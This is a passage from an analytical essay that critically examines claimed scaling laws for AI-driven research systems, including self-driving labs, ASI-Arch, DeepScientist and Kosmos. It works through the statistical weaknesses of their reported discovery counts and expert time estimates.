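A-Lab is a self-driving laboratory, meaning that software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. Researchers usually compare these laboratories with a reference strategy, such as choosing experiments at random. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments the reference strategy needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the laboratory needs. If random choice takes 120 experiments to find a good alloy and the laboratory takes 20, the factor is 6. The enhancement factor compares how good the results are after the same number of experiments.

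A review by Adesiji and colleagues, *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025), found a median acceleration factor of 6 in published work. The factor tended to be larger when the laboratory had more variables to adjust, presumably because random search is less effective in a larger space. Enhancement factors varied by more than two orders of magnitude but consistently peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per variable. After that the gap narrows, because the laboratory and the reference strategy are both approaching the best result available. A laboratory's measured advantage can therefore shrink as it runs more experiments, even while its results continue to improve.

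Prediction models are scored in a similar way. Matbench Discovery reports discovery acceleration factors of up to 5, meaning that the 10,000 crystals a model ranks as most stable include up to five times as many stable ones as 10,000 picked without a model. This factor also has a ceiling, which is 6 if one candidate in six is stable, because even a perfect model can't do better than picking only stable crystals.

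These factors are based on the number of experiments, not on how long each one takes. Running experiments faster multiplies the gain. A laboratory with an acceleration factor of 6 that also runs experiments five times as fast reaches its goal in a thirtieth of the time. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* gives one example of throughput, a system for thin-film solar cells that can make and test an estimated 216 devices per workday. Neither gain is a scaling law, since each only compares two ways of working.

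### What current systems do

The yeast laboratory at Chalmers that Wik described in September 2026 runs the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment and back. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) started from a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast. A logic program searched it for patterns, and a statistical model linked these to measurements of amino acids inside cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, each connecting the level of an amino acid to a trait such as resistance to a toxin. Language models designed the experiments, and robots grew the yeast and measured its chemistry.

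The team tested seven of the 1,933 hypotheses with new experiments and checked an eighth against data it already had. It also tested a ninth, which the system had derived from an earlier result. In three of the nine cases, the effect on the yeast went in the predicted direction and was specific to the compound tested. The level of the compound inside the cells also changed as predicted in only one of these three, in which arginine made caffeine more toxic.

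Some of the failed predictions were informative. The system predicted that lysine would make yeast more vulnerable to high concentrations of sugar, but lysine strongly protected the yeast. This result would count as a failure in a tally of confirmed hypotheses but as a success in a tally of new effects. People still prepared solutions, moved some plates between machines and reviewed the experiments for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues expect that scaling up the system will require selecting hypotheses strictly to get the most information from each run.

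Other groups are automating physics laboratories. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) comes with open-source software that takes a project from proposal through measurement to review.

The British research funder ARIA studied an AI scientist's reasoning without a physical laboratory. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes Albert, an AI scientist placed in five simulated worlds, each governed by about five invented laws. Albert had up to 24 hours to work out the laws by experimenting with simulated instruments. It did much better with newer language models. With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five laws of the chemistry world, and with Gemini 3.5 Flash it found every causal relationship in a world built to test causal reasoning. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, it found no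 more than three laws with either model.

These scores somewhat overstate the models' ability. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world, kept the best run, and did not deduct points for false laws. If a model is equally likely to find two or three laws in a single run, its best of three runs will have three laws seven times out of eight.

In a second test, Albert had to find the best mixture of 40 ingredients from noisy measurements, and every experiment after the fifteenth lowered its score. Surprisingly, letting it write its own programs or remember strategies from earlier runs did little by itself to improve its results. When Gemini 3.1 could write code, it found the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments per run, compared with 35 for GPT-5.4. Which model is better therefore depends on how heavily each experiment is penalized. The designers of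 a simulation can choose that penalty, but in a real laboratory an experiment can take a day of furnace time.

### Why experiments cap the output

A laboratory's output is the number of experiments it can run in a day divided by the number it needs for each success. By its corrected figures, A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days, or about 21 a day, and made 36 compounds, or one for every 9.8 experiments. That comes to 2.1 compounds a day. The other rows of the table show what would happen if one thing changed:

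| Change | Experiments per day | Experiments per compound | Compounds per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 times as many hypotheses, no better chosen | 21 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| Every target and recipe right first time | 21 | 1 | 21 |
| Ten times as many robots and furnaces | 208 | 9.8 | 21 |

Extra hypotheses don't raise output by themselves, because the laboratory is already running at capacity. They help only if the system can pick better ones from the longer list, and even perfect choices would raise output only about tenfold. If half of all experiments failed for reasons that no choice could prevent, such as a sample that melts, each compound would take at least two experiments on average, and the limit would fall to about 10 compounds a day. Going past the limit would require more equipment or faster experiments. In the terms of Whitfill and Wu's model, hypotheses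 and experiments are poor substitutes.

The laboratory's ceiling of 21 compounds a day could mislead anyone fitting a scaling law. As the AI improved, output would at first rise from 2 compounds a day to 4 and then 8, and a power law might fit those points well. It would then predict output far above the ceiling.

More equipment lets a laboratory run more experiments per day but does not shorten any of them. A-Lab, for example, held each sample at temperature for four hours. If a project needs ten day-long experiments, each depending on the one before, it takes ten days however many robots the laboratory has.

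Equipment can still make a large difference in fields where experiments are small. *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Gower, Korovin and colleagues, 2024) describes Genesis, a robot scientist for yeast biology with 1,000 miniature growth chambers. If each hypothesis needed 50 cultures for different doses, controls and repeats, Genesis could test all 1,933 of the Chalmers hypotheses in 97 loads. Gower and colleagues add that a robot scientist's theories should suit its hardware, because it can't act on a hypothesis it can't test.

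The shortage of experiments also limits the supply of data. Merchant and colleagues pointed out that materials science, unlike language or vision, can keep generating its own training data. That is true of DFT energies, which require only computation, but data on what forms in a furnace, including the failures, come from experiments. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, argue that such experimental data are too scarce, and synthesis too complex, for the approach that worked with language and images, and that AI needs to be combined with chemical insight. According to *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026), predictions now outpace synthesis by orders of magnitude, and automated synthesis has not considerably changed the overall rate of discovery.

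A trial inside a working laboratory could show how much AI predictions add when people still have to make and test the materials. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) reported such a trial, but in May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for its withdrawal. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, wrote that a company had introduced an AI tool to its 1,018 materials scientists in random order, and that those with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper in their proposal, which appeared two months before MIT's announcement.

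## Winning designs per GPU-hour in ASI-Arch and DeepScientist

Machine-learning experiments run on computers, so a laboratory can run more of them by buying more compute. Two systems from 2025 relied on this. ASI-Arch designs components for language models, and DeepScientist tries to improve on published methods in several areas of AI. Both teams counted the designs that beat an existing method and reported that the count rose roughly in line with computing power, measured in GPUs (the processors that train AI models) or GPU-hours (one GPU running for an hour).

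### How ASI-Arch works

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes its result as "the first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery itself". Its system, ASI-Arch, searches for new forms of linear attention, starting from DeltaNet, a human-made design. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation in standard attention but only doubles it in linear attention.

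Three agents share the work. The Researcher takes one of the ten best designs so far, looks at four others ranked between 11th and 50th, and writes the code for a modified version. It can also use notes from nearly 100 papers. A language model rejects proposals that are too similar to earlier ones. The Engineer trains a model with the new design and fixes the code if the run crashes. The Analyst compares the results with those of closely related designs and records its conclusions for later rounds.

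ASI-Arch ranks the designs by a fitness score:

Fitness = ⅓·[σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + J]

The two Δ terms are the improvements over DeltaNet in loss and in benchmark results. The function σ limits the range of each, so one very large gain can't dominate the score. J is a language model's rating of the design's novelty, complexity and efficiency, so a third of the score is a matter of judgement. If a model's loss is more than 10 per cent below DeltaNet's, ASI-Arch discards the design, assuming the model had access to the tokens it was supposed to predict.

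ASI-Arch first tried 1,773 designs in models with about 20 million parameters, each trained on a billion tokens. This took about 10,000 GPU-hours, and 1,350 designs beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks. Liu and colleagues then removed the overly complex ones and trained about 400 of the rest at around 340 million parameters, which took another 10,000 GPU-hours. They counted 106 of these as state of the art. Finally, they trained five of the best on 15 billion tokens.

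The scaling law is a plot of the cumulative number of winning designs against the GPU-hours used. The points lie close to a straight line, averaging one winning design per 189 GPU-hours.

### Why a straight line is weak evidence

A cumulative count can't fall, so it will rise with compute in any search that ever succeeds. If the chance of success stays constant, the count will rise in a straight line. Suppose each of the 400 larger models had the same 26.5 per cent chance of winning, regardless of what ASI-Arch had learned. There would be about 53 winners after 200 models and 106 after 400. Each model took about 25 GPU-hours to train, so the count would also rise in a straight line against GPU-hours.

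A straight line can also fit the count closely when the success rate changes. If the rate had fallen steadily from 32 to 21 per cent, there would have been 58 or 59 winners at the halfway point instead of 53, and a straight line would still account for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the count. A design becomes a winner only after its larger model has been trained, so the shape of the plot depends partly on the order in which candidates entered the second stage.

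A plot of the number of new winners in each equal block of compute would be more informative. If the system were not learning, this plot would be flat apart from random scatter. If the first 200 larger models had produced 44 winners and the next 200 had produced 62, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. An even better test would be to run the same language model without its memory of past experiments, using the same amount of compute. Liu and colleagues did not remove parts of the system one at a time to see what each contributed, because every design takes so much compute.

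To be counted, a new design only has to beat the original baseline, not earlier winners, so once ASI-Arch has found one good design, small variations on it may count as well. The 106 winners include FusionGate-X, FusionGate-XL, FusionGate-XR and FusionGateX. Liu and colleagues found that the winners relied on a core set of proven components, such as gates, which control how much of each signal passes through. Reusing these components may be sensible engineering, but it makes it doubtful that the winners are 106 separate discoveries.

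A stricter rule would count only records, meaning designs that beat every earlier one. With no learning, the nth design has a 1/n chance of being a record, so records become rarer as designs accumulate. The expected number among 106 designs is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/106, or only about five. If the number of records had kept rising in proportion to compute, luck could not explain it.

### The best of many tries

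Liu and colleagues also report that the average quality of the 50 best designs improved throughout the search. This sounds like evidence of learning, but the best of a growing collection tends to improve even if each new item is chosen at random. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of n random tries lies roughly √(2·ln n) standard deviations above the mean. The formula is somewhat too high for small n, so the table also gives the more exact value. The last column applies it to designs with an average benchmark score of 42 and a standard deviation of 0.5:

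| Random tries | √(2·ln n) | More exact value | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 42.8 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 43.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 43.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 43.9 |

The average of the top 50 would also rise with random designs, from about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean after 200 tries to about 2.3 after 1,773. The best score would show learning only if it rose faster than it does for random tries from the same language model. The average of all new designs is a simpler measure, since it stays flat under random search. If each batch of 50 designs was better on average than the one before, ASI-Arch was learning to propose better designs.

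There is some indirect evidence that analysing past experiments helped produce the winning designs. Liu and colleagues used a language model to trace the origin of each design's components. It attributed 44.8 per cent of the winners' components to analysis of past experiments, compared with 37.7 per cent for the other designs. But later designs had more experiments to draw on, so timing may explain part of the difference.

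Measurement error makes the problem worse, because a search for the highest score also selects for lucky scores. ASI-Arch tested each small model on 500 questions from each of seven benchmarks, which leaves a random error of about 0.8 percentage points in the average score. If 1,773 designs were equally good and their errors were independent, the top one would appear about 2.7 points better than it was. The effect is smaller if all designs are tested on the same questions, because they then share some of the error.

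The best small model, HyenaMAFR, scored 4.1 points above Gated DeltaNet, an improved version of DeltaNet that Liu and colleagues used as a second baseline. At the larger size, its lead was only 1.3 points. Ten of the highest-scoring small models among the winners had an average lead of about 1.35 points at the larger size, about the same as the average for all the winners. Within this group, then, a design's score as a small model was a poor predictor of its gain at the larger size. The relation might be stronger across all 1,773 designs, since the winners had already passed two rounds of selection.

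### How well ASI-Arch's winners hold up

Most winners beat Gated DeltaNet by one to two points at the larger size, but AdaptiveEntropyGateNet led by only 0.27. The tables give one score per design, with no range across repeated training runs, so it is unclear how many of the narrow wins would recur in a second run.

The leads over Gated DeltaNet shrank with scale. ContentSharpRouter, one of the five finalists, had a training loss 0.26 below Gated DeltaNet's as a small model and 0.05 below it as a larger one. When Liu and colleagues trained the finalists on 15 times as much text, ContentSharpRouter's lead on the same seven benchmarks also fell, from 1.3 points to 1.0, and the lead of another finalist, FusionGatedFIRNet, fell from 1.9 to 0.8. Regression towards the mean would produce a fall like this, because the first scores helped select the winners. The designs may also matter less when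 a model has more data.

Still, there is good evidence that the finalists are better than the baselines. Liu and colleagues also tested how well they predicted text from WikiText and LAMBADA, which were not among the seven benchmarks. All five did better on both than DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2, another efficient design. On WikiText, the best finalist's loss was about 0.03 lower than that of Mamba2, the strongest baseline. Selection on the seven benchmarks can't easily explain this modest gain.

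Differences in model size might explain part of the result. Liu and colleagues gave the larger models the same configuration as DeltaNet, which has 340 million parameters, but they found that most of the designs had between 400 and 600 million. They removed designs with excessive parameter counts before training, so the models they compared may have been closer in size. They did not compare speed, because they had not written the specialised code that each new design would need to run efficiently. Speed is the main reason for using linear attention, so a design with a lower loss may still be a worse choice in practice.

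At least one listed winner doesn't fit the stated rules. SpectralContextMixer did worse than DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks as a small model, so it should not have reached the second stage. The recorded loss may be an error, since the table marks it as an improvement. One entry barely affects a total of 106, but the count depends on applying the same rule to every design.

### From 5,000 ideas to 21 successes

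DeepScientist works on a broader range of problems. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave it three published methods to improve. One finds which agent caused a team of AI agents to fail, another speeds up text generation in language models, and the third detects AI-written text.

DeepScientist treats research as a search in which each test takes a lot of resources. A language model proposes ideas and rates each from 0 to 100 for usefulness, quality and how much the system might learn from trying it. The system adds up the three ratings and tests the idea with the highest total. A coding agent implements it on top of the published method, and if the result beats that method, other agents run further experiments and write a paper. All results, including failures, go into a shared memory. Three human experts checked the outputs.

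Most ideas were never tested, and very few of the tested ones worked:

| Task | Ideas | Tested | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI text | 2,472 | 600 | 7 | 1.2% |
| Finding the agent at fault | 1,077 | 196 | 12 | 6.1% |
| Faster text generation | 1,330 | 312 | 2 | 0.6% |
| Total | 4,879 | 1,108 | 21 | 1.9% |

Unlike ASI-Arch, DeepScientist had a control. Weng and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each of the three tasks, and the success rate was effectively zero. At the rates in the table, those 300 tests should have produced about eight successes, so the system's choice of ideas clearly helped. Nearly all of that evidence comes from the task of finding the agent at fault, where about six successes were expected. On each of the other two tasks, 100 random ideas could easily have produced no successes even if the system's selection made no difference.

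The experts also examined 300 of the failed tests. About 60 per cent had stopped early because of implementation errors, and most of the others brought no improvement. If the ideas in the stopped tests were as good as the rest, error-free coding would have raised the number of successes from 21 to about 50 without more ideas or tests. A better coding model could therefore raise output as much as a large increase in compute.

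The compute DeepScientist used per success is hard to determine. Weng and colleagues report over 20,000 GPU-hours in total, or about 18 per test, but put the average test at roughly one GPU-hour. Further experiments, failed attempts and idle processors may account for the difference. Any comparison with another system would depend on which figure is used. The total cost was about $100,000, or nearly $5,000 per success.

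Each success counts as one, however large or small the improvement. The best method for speeding up text generation raised the rate from 190.25 to 193.90 tokens per second, or 1.9 per cent. The best method for finding the agent at fault, A2P, raised accuracy from 16.67 to 47.46 per cent on one part of a benchmark and from 12.07 to 29.31 per cent on another.

A winner like A2P can also be checked against the best of many random tries. On the second part, the scores match 7 correct answers out of 58 for the original method and 17 for A2P. Of the 196 ideas tested on this task, about 80 probably ran without errors. If all 80 were as good as the original method and differed only by chance, the best would be expected to get 13 or 14 answers right, or about 23 per cent. A2P scored 17 points above the original method, but only about 6 points above that expected best. The best of the 80 would reach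 17 correct answers by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, and A2P's much larger gain on the other part also makes luck an unlikely explanation.

Weng and colleagues asked three experienced researchers to review DeepScientist's five papers. The reviewers praised the ideas but criticised weaknesses in the evidence, including missing comparisons with important baselines and too few tests on standard benchmarks. Such tests would show whether a success holds up outside the setting where the system found it.

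### Findings against the number of GPUs

To see how output scales, Weng and colleagues ran DeepScientist for one week with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 GPUs. Each GPU ran its own copy of the system and worked on a different weakness of the existing method. The copies shared their findings every five cycles. The runs produced 0, 0, 1, 4 and 11 successes, respectively, which Weng and colleagues described as a near-linear relationship.

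This is a better design than a cumulative plot because it varies the budget, but it has only five points, each a single count, and two of them are zero. A constant success rate would explain them fairly well. The five runs produced 16 successes in 31 GPU-weeks, or about 0.5 per GPU-week, so a constant rate predicts about 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 successes. The 16-GPU run produced 11, but a count with an expected value of 8 reaches 11 or more about a fifth of the time.

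Fitting a power law to the five counts gives an exponent of about 1.9, with a 95 per cent range from about 1 to 3. At the lower end, doubling the GPUs doubles the successes, and at the upper end it multiplies them by eight. This range assumes that successes are independent, which they probably aren't. In text detection, for example, DeepScientist produced three methods in two weeks, and the later ones built on the first. When successes build on earlier ones, counts vary more from run to run, and the true range is wider.

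Weng and colleagues suggest that the shared memory makes the copies more productive, because each can learn from the others' successes and failures. That would give an exponent above 1, unless duplicated work cancelled out the gain. One could test this by comparing 16 copies that share memory with 16 that don't, repeating each condition several times. It would also help to give every run the same list of weaknesses, because in the original experiment a run with more GPUs also had more starting points, and some weaknesses are probably easier to fix than others.

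The week-long runs were too short to show whether the pace would last. If the largest run used only the 16 GPUs shown in the plot, it produced 11 successes from about 2,700 GPU-hours, or one per 244 GPU-hours. The whole project produced about one per 950. Successes may have become harder to find as the easy improvements ran out, or the two figures may count compute differently. Distinguishing these explanations would require longer runs that record new successes each week.

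### Later systems

The abstract of *DeepScientist* on the website of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, gives the same totals for compute, ideas and tests. *AutoSOTA* (2026), a paper on a rival system, criticises DeepScientist and similar projects for concentrating on ideas or manuscripts and lacking the sustained, reliable execution needed to beat strong baselines. DeepScientist's high rate of implementation errors supports the criticism about reliability, but the system ran over 1,000 experiments, so it is not mainly a generator of ideas.

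Several of ASI-Arch's developers have continued the search for linear attention designs with a newer system. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) starts with about 150 notes from 100 papers, trains promising designs at about 340 million parameters to see whether their gains persist, and checks that no model can see future tokens. These safeguards are useful, but they apply only to the new system's own candidates. To estimate how many of ASI-Arch's 106 winners are real improvements, another group would have to retrain a random sample several times each and score them on tests the search didn't use. This is possible because Liu and colleagues have released the designs and the code.

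Baselines have also improved since 2025. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) cites Gated DeltaNet-2, a linear attention design from 2026. A count of designs that beat the original Gated DeltaNet can't be compared with a count of designs that beat a stronger successor, even if both searches use the same compute.

Comparisons between systems also need precise figures for compute, which not every group can publish. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) describes a system that runs five searches for each task, so it could show how much results vary by chance. Because of policy restrictions, it reports GPU-hours only as tens, hundreds or thousands. If one run took "hundreds" of GPU-hours and another took "thousands", the second may have used barely more compute or nearly a hundred times as much. If the second run produced twice as many winning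 designs, the exponent could be anywhere from 0.15 to far above 1.

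## Kosmos and the count of valuable findings per cycle

ASI-Arch and DeepScientist counted a design when it beat an existing method on a benchmark. Most sciences have no such score, so people have to decide what counts as a finding. Edison Scientific, a company spun out of FutureHouse, launched Kosmos, the successor to Robin, in November 2025. It asked scientists how many valuable findings Kosmos had produced after 5, 10 and 20 cycles, and reported that the number grew linearly.

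### How Kosmos works

A scientist gives Kosmos a research objective and a dataset of up to about 5 gigabytes. Kosmos then works in cycles of up to ten parallel tasks (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). Some tasks go to an agent that searches the literature, and the others go to an agent that writes and runs analysis code. Kosmos adds a summary of each result to a structured world model, a shared record of the run's findings so far, and uses it to choose the next tasks. When Kosmos judges the objective complete, after up to 12 hours, it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it.

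Kosmos has a world model because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. According to the launch announcement by Rodriques and Hinks (2025), also titled *Kosmos*, this restricted how many steps Robin could take. The world model keeps a shared record, so a result from the first cycle can still influence the twentieth.

An average run involves about 200 rollouts, each one agent's attempt at one task. The 166 analysis rollouts produce 42,000 lines of code, or about 250 lines per rollout, and the 36 literature rollouts cover 1,500 papers, or about 40 papers per rollout.

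### An example from the mouse brain

Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries, including three that reproduce results human researchers had already obtained and four that they describe as new. One of the reproductions concerns mice whose brains are protected from injury by cooling. Researchers had activated neurons that regulate body temperature, which put the mice into a state resembling torpor. These mice suffered smaller brain injuries, but activating the same neurons did not help mice that were kept warm.

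Kosmos received measurements of small molecules in the brains of 17 mice and was asked to identify metabolic changes that might explain the protection. The researchers had not yet published their own answer, so Kosmos could not look it up. After checking the quality of the data and putting the measurements on a logarithmic scale, it compared the groups and found that the largest changes were in the metabolism of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The raw materials for recycling nucleotides had become scarcer and the recycled products more abundant. The literature agent found that cells are known to save energy by recycling nucleotides when they are cold or short of oxygen. Kosmos concluded that cooling increases this recycling, as the human team had. Nine of its 15 most-changed molecules were also in the team's top 15.

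Kosmos also tried to rule out that the cells were making more nucleotides from scratch. It found no strong correlation between the products and the raw materials for new synthesis. But the data showed only how much of each molecule was present 30 minutes after the neurons were activated. An amount can rise because cells recycle more, make more or use less, and a single measurement can't distinguish these causes. Mitchener and colleagues accept that this conclusion isn't definitive. Someone counting findings could therefore credit this analysis with one finding or two, though the second is unproven.

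The choice of input also affected the result. In preliminary runs for this discovery and two others, Kosmos focused on different things depending on how people had prepared the data.

### What "linear" means with three points

Mitchener and colleagues state in their abstract that the number of valuable findings grows linearly with cycles, but in the main text they say only that it scales with cycles. They plot the average count at 5, 10 and 20 cycles without fitting a formula.

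The same groups of scientists also estimated how long the findings would have taken them without AI. For 20 cycles the average was 6.14 months. This was roughly double the estimate for 5 cycles, although the run was four times as long. As a power law, that is an exponent of about 0.5, since 4^0.5 = 2. Rodriques and Hinks describe the relation between estimated time and cycles as linear too, and call it one of the first inference-time scaling laws for scientific research, inference-time compute being another name for test-time compute. A straight line and a power law can both fit, because a straight line need not start at zero. The table rounds the estimates to 3 months at 5 cycles and 6 months at 20, and draws both curves through them:

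| Cycles | Straight line (months) | Power law with exponent 0.5 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 6 | 6 |
| 80 | 18 | 12 |

The straight line gives two months of work at zero cycles, so it must be wrong for very short runs. Between 5 and 20 cycles the two curves are almost the same. At 10 cycles they differ by about a quarter of a month, while the standard deviation of the scientists' estimates for 20 cycles was 2.49 months. At 80 cycles the difference would be large, but nobody has tested that.

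If the number of findings was proportional to cycles, it quadrupled while the estimated time only doubled. Each finding added after the fifth cycle would then represent, on average, a third as much work as an earlier one. The later findings might be easier, follow from the earlier ones, or partly repeat them.

An exponent of 0.5 would also favor short runs. Four separate runs of 5 cycles would produce 12 months' worth of findings, compared with 6 months' worth from one run of 20, so they would yield more distinct findings as long as less than half of their output was duplicated. Rodriques and Hinks say they often run Kosmos several times on one objective because each run may take a different direction. Some discoveries may need a chain of steps too long for a short run, so it would be worth comparing the two approaches directly.

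Evidence on longer runs is limited. Kosmos ran for 35 cycles in a study of proteins in neurons from people with Alzheimer's disease, and wrote reports after the 8th and the 35th. Mitchener and colleagues found the earlier report more cohesive. They wrote new titles and summaries based on it, which Kosmos used to produce a final report drawing on all 35 cycles. Rodriques and Hinks also say that Kosmos is more likely to pursue spurious correlations in longer runs, and that the value of a run might start to fall beyond some length.

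### Two estimates of the work in a run

Expert-equivalent time, meaning the time people would need for the same work, is an attractive measure because it puts findings from different fields on one scale. Mitchener and colleagues estimated it in two ways. Besides asking the scientists, they counted the tasks in six runs, allowing 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for an analysis. For an average run:

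(1,500 × 0.25 hours + 166 × 2 hours) / 174 hours per month ≈ 4.1 months

This calculation can't show whether research output scales, because it measures activity. If Kosmos did twice as many tasks and the extra ones produced no findings, the estimate would still double. It also assumes that a person would read all 1,500 papers, when an expert might need far fewer. A typical set of reports contains three or four discovery narratives, each based on eight or nine rollouts, so at most 36 of the 200 or so rollouts directly support what Kosmos reports. At the average time per rollout, those 36 represent about three weeks of work. That underestimates the whole project, since people also follow leads that come to nothing, but it indicates how much the estimate depends on counting every rollout.

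The survey figure of 6.14 months comes from seven respondents. Its 95 per cent interval is about 3.8 to 8.4 months, which includes the calculated 4.1 months, so the two estimates don't clearly disagree. But the calculation is in one person's working hours, while respondents were asked for calendar time and, separately, the number of full-time staff. Six calendar months could mean three months of work for someone who spends half the week on the project, or twelve for a team of two.

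Rodriques and Hinks concede that human estimates of time saved are "intrinsically suspect". As a check, they point out that the three reproduced discoveries had each taken people about four months. This is better evidence because it comes from work people actually did, although they note that the researchers may also have been doing other things during those months. It isn't evidence about scaling, because it doesn't compare short runs with long ones.

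### How many statements are correct

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked experts to check them without seeing Kosmos's code or sources. The experts supported 79.4 per cent. They publish percentages for each type of statement but not the numbers behind them. Only one set of whole numbers adds up to 102 and matches all the percentages:

| Type of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
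|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The intervals treat the statements as independent. Statements from the same report can share an error, so the true uncertainty is greater.

Interpretations, which combine results into a conclusion, are the closest to what most people would call a finding, and they were the least reliable. In one case, a type of fat made up 31.0 per cent of a class of membrane lipids in cooled mice and 30.0 per cent in warm ones. Kosmos interpreted this as an adaptation that could protect cell membranes. The expert rejected this, partly because the figure for untreated mice was in between, at 30.6 per cent, and the change might be too small to matter. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to treat statistically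 significant results as scientifically valuable.

Even 57.9 per cent may be too high, because the experts were told to assume that the results behind each interpretation were correct. If an interpretation rests on one analysis and their errors are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.855 × 0.579, or about 50 per cent.

False findings change the exponent only if accuracy varies with run length, and Mitchener and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for 5, 10 and 20 cycles. If Kosmos pursues more spurious correlations in longer runs, as Rodriques and Hinks have observed, the exponent for correct findings is lower than the one for all findings.

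### What the judges were asked

The questionnaire asked the scientists how many findings in a report they "found to be valuable or significant". It did not define what counted as one finding, ask them to check whether each finding was true, or explain how to count overlapping findings. A discovery narrative contains about 25 claims, so one scientist might count the whole narrative as one finding while another counts several of its claims separately.

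The judges had to recall a similar claim of their own, and how long it had taken, before they saw the report. This may have made their time estimates more realistic, but it also gave them a number to start from. If they stayed close to that number for every report, the estimates for short and long runs would be too similar, and the true exponent would be above 0.5.

A judge who knows that a report comes from a longer run may expect more from it and count more of its findings as valuable. Rodriques and Hinks say the evaluation of the shorter runs was blinded. Mitchener and colleagues don't describe blinding in their methods, so it is unclear what the judges knew or in what order they read the reports. Removing the cycle number might not be enough, since someone who has read the 20-cycle report on their own data could probably recognise a shorter version. All ten people credited with evaluating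 Kosmos's output are also co-authors of the paper. One of them, Hinks, works at Edison, and another is affiliated with FutureHouse.

Small corrections for these problems can change the exponent considerably. Suppose that judges list 5 findings after 5 cycles and 20 after 20. These numbers are invented, as are the corrections:

| Findings counted | 5 cycles | 20 cycles | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
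| All that the judges list | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| After removing false ones | 4 | 12 | 0.79 |
| After merging those that overlap | 4 | 9 | 0.58 |
| After removing one accepted only because the run was long | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

With these corrections, growth that looked proportional has the same exponent as the time estimates. The real corrections could be smaller or larger. To measure them, other experts could check every finding for accuracy and merge duplicates under a written rule, without knowing which run each finding came from.

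### Tests of Kosmos's findings

Mitchener and colleagues followed up several of the discoveries. In a study of solar cells, Kosmos reported that the current fell steadily with higher concentrations of solvent vapour during manufacture. The researchers who supplied the data had not reported this, but later confirmed it. In another study, Kosmos proposed that neurons in a vulnerable part of the ageing mouse brain lose the proteins that keep an "eat me" signal hidden from immune cells. The pattern also appeared in a second mouse dataset, though more weakly, and in data from people with Alzheimer's disease. These checks support the change in gene activity, but they don't show that immune cells remove the neurons. Edison said in November 2025 that laboratory tests were under way.

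Kosmos also made mistakes within otherwise successful studies. It correctly linked the protein SOD2 to scarring of the heart, as a human analysis also did. It then suggested that a genetic variant affects SOD2 by disrupting a particular binding site, but databases of predicted sites list none at that position.

Working outside Edison, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about how cells and patients respond to radiation. They compared each proposed gene or set of genes with thousands chosen at random from the same data. They judged one hypothesis false and one uncertain, and found good support for part of the third.

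The hypothesis they judged false was that cells with more active DNA repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. The correlation was weak and in the wrong direction, and 76 per cent of random gene sets correlated at least as strongly. But the data covered only four cell lines. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, so even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would arise by chance one time in twelve. Four cell lines were too few to confirm or refute the hypothesis, so Kosmos should not have presented it as a discovery.

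The uncertain result was a set of 12 genes for predicting whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. It ranked patients by risk better than 98 per cent of random sets, but more than a third of random sets had an equally large effect on risk. Nusrat and Nusrat suspect the 12-gene set mainly reflects how fast tumour cells divide, which many other gene sets would also capture.

The third hypothesis named two genes. One, OGT, did no better than random genes. The activity of the other, CDO1, correlated at 0.70 with part of the radiation response across 16 breast cancer cell lines, and only 0.39 per cent of random genes did as well. But Kosmos had found CDO1 in the same data, which Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge reusing. About 78 of 20,000 genes would do as well, so a search for strong correlations would turn up a gene like this even if none had any real influence. A new set of cell lines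 would be a much better test. The results also illustrate the problem of counting, since the success rate is one in three by hypothesis but one in four if the two genes count separately.

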